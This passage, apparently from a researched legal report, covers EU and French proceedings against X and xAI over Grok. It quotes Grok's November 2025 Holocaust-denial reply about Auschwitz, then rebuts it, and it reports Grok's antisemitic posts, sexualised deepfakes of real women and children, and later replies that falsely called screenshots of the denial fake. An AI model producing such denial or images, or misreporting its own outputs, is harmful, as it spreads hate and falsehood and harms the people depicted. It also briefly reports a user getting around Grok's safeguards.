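Poland still had a case. The text of the DSA in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* requires X's risk assessments to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state, so X could not ignore a problem just because it appeared in Polish. The antisemitic posts also strengthened the complaint, since incitement to hatred against Jews is a crime across the EU, while insulting a politician often is not.

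### What the Commission did

In July 2025 the Commission said it was taking the problem "very seriously" but did not say what legal steps it might take. It has not published a formal answer to the letter.

On 19 September 2025 the Commission did ask X about some of the text posts. Its request for information about Grok included questions about the antisemitic content from the summer, according to the Commission's press release as reproduced by IT-Online. The release does not mention the insults to Polish politicians or say whether Gawkowski's letter prompted the request. X's answers are not public.

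The formal investigation came only after the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok. In January 2026 the European Commission said it had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok's features until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened proceedings (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X should have sent it a special risk report before introducing Grok's features. It also extended an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

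The announcement focuses on illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being, and gives sexualised images as its example. It mentions the antisemitic posts only as background and does not mention insults. The Commission could still consider Grok's written replies, because the investigation covers Grok's functions on X in general, including text generation, but it has not said that it will. PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister* reports that Gawkowski welcomed the principle that EU rules also apply to Silicon Valley companies. His own post about the investigation concerned the images.

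The investigation was still open in early December 2026. A month earlier, the Commission's list showed no preliminary findings on Grok. The Commission moved faster in its first case against X, issuing preliminary findings after about seven months, though it took almost two years to impose the €120 million fine. A July 2026 entry recording that the Commission accepted an action plan from X appears to belong to that first case.

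### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and she argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which integrated services to leave out of these reports. She also notes that Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The third report covers the year to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025), so it could not have described Grok's July insults to people in Poland, which came eight days later. But a risk assessment is supposed to cover foreseeable harm as well as past incidents. X already had reason to assess Grok by the end of June, because the chatbot had been posting public replies for almost four months, including the "white genocide" replies in May.

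Images prompted the investigation, but if the Commission finds that X should have assessed Grok, X could have to examine the chatbot's written replies as well as its images. The Commission would not need to decide whether any particular insult to Tusk was illegal.

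## France's criminal investigation, from November 2025

When Grok denied in November 2025 that the Nazis had gassed people at Auschwitz, French prosecutors already had a criminal case open against X and could add the statement to it. The case dated from 12 January 2025, when the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports about X's algorithm, the software that decides which posts users see. Both alleged that someone might be using it for foreign interference. One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Emmanuel Macron's party. According to Hendrix (2026) in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, Bothorel complained that the range of voices on X had narrowed and that Musk was personally intervening in how it was run. The other came from a cybersecurity director in the civil service, who had noticed a "major modification"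 of the algorithm and a surge of hateful content.

On 9 July 2025, the day Turkey and Poland reacted to Grok's insults, prosecutors passed the investigation to the gendarmerie, a national police force. The timing looks like a coincidence. The Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025) announced the step on 11 July without mentioning Grok. It named two offences, tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, and said the investigation covered individuals as well as the company.

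### The reply about Auschwitz

On 17 November 2025, a user replying to a post about a French neo-Nazi asked Grok to comment. Grok replied in French that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed facilities "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", with ventilation suited to that purpose rather than to mass executions. Zyklon B was a pesticide that released hydrogen cyanide, and Grok added that the cyanide traces at the site were too small to have come from repeated killings. The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper, also quotes Grok as saying that the "narrative" of extermination survived because of laws against questioning it, one-sided education and a cultural taboo.

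All of this is false. More than a million people died at Auschwitz, most of them Jews, and the SS murdered most of the victims in gas chambers with Zyklon B. The evidence includes the SS's own documents, the testimony of survivors and other witnesses, and photographs that the resistance took. The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the site, set this out in a public protest on 19 November and explained that the ventilation cleared the gas from the chambers after each killing. Small traces of cyanide are not evidence against the gassings either, because the gas kills people at a far lower concentration than it takes to kill lice.

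The claims are old, and The JC points out that they closely resemble those of David Irving, a British writer who sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier. Irving lost in 2000, when the High Court in London found that what she had written was substantially true.

The reply was still online at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday 19 November and had a million views by then, according to an AFP report in The Times of Israel, *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. The JC reports that the reply stayed up for three days.

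Grok's later posts contradicted each other. Some said that the reply had been wrong and was now deleted, and called the reality of the Holocaust "indisputable". Another claimed that the screenshots of the original were fake, although AFP had found the reply itself on X. Grok generates each public reply separately, so a correction in one does not prevent a denial in the next. X added no clarification of its own. Adamson (2025) reports in *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* that the Associated Press asked Grok about Auschwitz on 21 November and got answers that appeared accurate.

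xAI had given a detailed explanation of the antisemitic replies of July, but it is not known to have explained this one.

### Reports, complaints and the prosecutor's decision

Within two days, on 19 November, the prosecutor's office told AFP that it had added the posts to its existing investigation and would analyse "the functioning of the AI". As well as asking whether the words were illegal, investigators might learn from this analysis whether xAI's instructions, the training material or a web search had led to the reply.

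Three ministers, including Roland Lescure, reported the posts to the prosecutor under article 40 of the code of criminal procedure. This article requires officials to report any offence they learn of in their work, but the prosecutor can decide whether to act. The ministers called the content "manifestly illicit" and thought it could amount to racially motivated defamation as well as Holocaust denial. The authorities also referred the posts to Pharos, the police portal for illegal online content, and alerted Arcom, the media and digital regulator, to possible breaches of the DSA.

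The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme went further and announced a joint criminal complaint, along with their own approaches to Pharos and Arcom. The announcement appeared in LDH's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X*, dated 20 November. The groups argued that the reply was predictable because X's algorithms favour hateful content and its moderation is weak. This criticism applies to X in general, and they offered no evidence of how this particular reply came about.

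A complaint gives the complainant a stronger position than an article 40 report gives the official who makes it. Sénat's *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine par la lutte contre le racisme* (2026), a government bill sent to the upper house of parliament, explains the difference. The official only assists the prosecution, whereas a complainant seeks a conviction, and a victim can take the complaint to an investigating judge if the prosecutor has not acted after three months.

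### What the law forbids

Holocaust denial is a crime in France under Article 24 bis of the press law of 29 July 1881, which prohibits publicly contesting the existence of crimes against humanity as the Nuremberg tribunal's statute defines them. The crimes must have been committed by an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, such as the SS, or by someone whom a French or international court has convicted of them. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

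Parliament added the article in 1990. Deniers had been escaping the older rules against racist speech by wording their claims cautiously and presenting them as historical research, according to the *Commentaire Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* of France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel. Opponents objected that the state was creating an official historical truth. The court upheld the article in January 2016.

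Courts read the word "contest" broadly, to include outright denial, casting doubt, insinuation, and grossly understating the number of victims in bad faith. Grok's reply fits this reading well, because it discussed building plans, chemical residues and "controversial independent analyses" in the pseudo-scholarly style that Parliament had in mind.

The statement must also be public, which a reply with a million views clearly is. The article does not cover confidential exchanges, and a private chat with Grok would probably count as one.

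Prosecutors have one year to bring a case over such a statement. The Paris office took its next major procedural step less than six months after the reply appeared.

### Deepfakes, a search and two empty chairs

Between late December 2025 and early January 2026, users got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children on X. The French government called the content "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). On 2 January the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that it would investigate the sexual deepfakes after complaints from members of parliament. X restricted the editing of images of real people on 14 January, but later tests found that the restrictions did not fully work. MLex's *X warned by French media regulator on Grok’s sexualized images* (2026) reports that Arcom, the regulator,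 warned on 15 January that X would be liable if it failed to act on reports of such images.

On 3 February investigators searched X's Paris offices, with the EU police agency Europol present. In a statement that day, the Parquet de Paris (2026) listed seven offences, including contestation of crimes against humanity. It summoned Musk, as X's de facto manager at the time, and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino, as its legal manager, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. It also called X employees as witnesses. The chief prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, called the approach "constructive" and said it aimed to make X comply with French law. The interviews would let the two executives give their side and set out any changes they planned. Her office also left X and now posts its announcements on LinkedIn and Instagram.

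Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came. Prosecutors said only that they had "taken note" and that the investigation would continue, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026).

### The judicial investigation

On 6 May 2026 the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation (*information judiciaire*), the stage at which investigating judges take over a case from the prosecutor. Its announcement the next day, again by the Parquet de Paris, lists nine heads of charge:

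- complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, and distributing sexual deepfakes;
- collecting personal data unlawfully, processing it without proper security, and violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence;
- falsifying the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one;
- running an online platform to enable illicit transactions;
- contestation of crimes against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok".

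The three charges in the second group were new. The rest repeat the February list, where possession and distribution of images of minors were separate items. Only the last charge concerns what Grok wrote, so the Auschwitz reply may have little effect on whether the case as a whole succeeds.

Some of the other charges against X may be difficult to use. Prosecutors rely on the offences of illegally running a platform and of obstructing or falsifying a data-processing system. In July 2026 a report on disinformation by the Sénat (2026) recommended clearer wording for both offences, to make them easier to apply to illegal content.

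Prosecutors asked the judges to place X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation (*mise en examen*), which would make them named suspects in a judicial investigation but is not a conviction. The judges would normally summon the suspects and hear them first. If they stayed away again, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, so Musk cannot avoid it by staying out of France.

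The judges decide whether to place Musk under formal investigation, and they had apparently not decided by late August. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was still calling for his formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September. No decision had become public by early December 2026.

### X's defence and the American response

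X has rejected the case since July 2025, when it called the investigation "politically motivated" and accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. It said the authorities had demanded its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and that it had not complied. It also said the authorities wanted to consult researchers, whose motives it questioned. After the search, X called the raid "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and Musk spoke of a "political attack".

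Beccuau answered in the May announcement that the case had begun with reports to the justice system and that its purpose was to enforce the law and protect victims online and offline.

X can argue that the case is political, since Bothorel belongs to the president's party and ministers reported the Auschwitz reply. It can also argue that the process is unfair, since a prosecutor has used a book to call for action against a suspect whose case judges are still considering. But who reported the reply does not affect whether it was legal, and Hendrix notes that so much of the evidence is public that it is difficult to call the allegations baseless.

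Free speech is a weak defence against the Holocaust denial charge. The European Court of Human Rights and the commission that preceded it repeatedly rejected complaints from people convicted of denying the Holocaust, as the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary recounts. In *Garaudy v. France*, the court held that disputing such clearly established facts was an abuse of freedom of expression. X has focused its public statements on the algorithm and the investigation as a whole, and has not defended the reply in them.

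In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had refused, in a letter, to help the investigation, which it considered politically motivated. The Paris prosecutor's office said that it knew of no such letter and stressed its judicial independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026). Noude writes that a month earlier Brousse had sent the American authorities two reports, one of them to the stock market regulator about possible market manipulation. A refusal to help could particularly hamper the analysis of how Grok works, because xAI is American and probably keeps most of the relevant records in the United States.

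### Who denied the Holocaust?

Prosecutors can easily show that the Auschwitz reply was public and contested the Holocaust, but showing who committed the offence, and with what intent, will be much harder.

Article 24 bis does not mention intent. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, courts therefore infer it from the statement by asking whether its content shows that the author was aware of calling the crimes into question. They also consider how objective or partisan the author was, to separate criticism from denial. In *Pourvoi n° 22-83.959* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, added that judges must assess the meaning and scope of the words, using outside evidence if necessary.

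This method works when a person wrote the text, but nobody wrote Grok's reply or checked it before it was posted, so its wording is not evidence of anyone's state of mind. Prosecutors would have to prove intent from other evidence, such as what Musk or the staff knew and did.

Quartz (2026) reports allegations that Musk and X knew that people were using Grok to produce and circulate Holocaust denial. If prosecutors can prove this, a court might infer intent from the decision to keep the chatbot running. At the least, the company knew from the July replies praising Hitler that Grok could produce antisemitic posts. The delay in deleting the reply after the Auschwitz Memorial's protest might also count against X. But X could have known that Grok might go wrong without wanting it to deny the Holocaust, and the slow deletion may have been mere negligence.

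The case against Yaccarino looks weakest on this charge because she left X in July 2025, four months before the reply. The prosecutor's announcement does not specify which charges apply to which suspect.

Another reason the companies may escape the contestation charge is that French press law currently excludes companies from criminal liability for this offence. It holds individuals responsible instead, normally the director of the publication first and then the author. To convict xAI or X Corp of contestation, prosecutors would probably have to persuade a court that these rules do not apply to a chatbot's posts. The other eight charges do not depend on whether the rules apply.

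The only other party who could be held responsible is the user, and xAI prefers to hold users responsible. In July 2026, xAI sued a user it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Nothing public suggests that the person who asked Grok for a comment in November 2025 did anything similar.

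The wording of the charge does not establish who committed the offence. In February prosecutors listed contestation of crimes against humanity, and in May they added that Grok had "facilitated" it. This implies that an unidentified person or company committed the offence by means of the chatbot. An Associated Press report in Newsday described the charge as "complicity" in denial, but prosecutors used that word only for the images of minors. Complicity would still require somebody else to have committed the main offence.

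The government's bill of July 2026 would remove part of the difficulty by making companies criminally liable for contestation and replacing the word "contested" with "denied, minimised or trivialised in an outrageous manner". It would also let the police demand the removal of manifestly illegal denial that could seriously disturb public order. A hosting company that failed to comply within 24 hours would risk a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. As of early December 2026, the bill was not known to have been adopted. The new liability could not cover the Auschwitz reply in any case, because French criminal law does not apply harsher rules to earlier acts.
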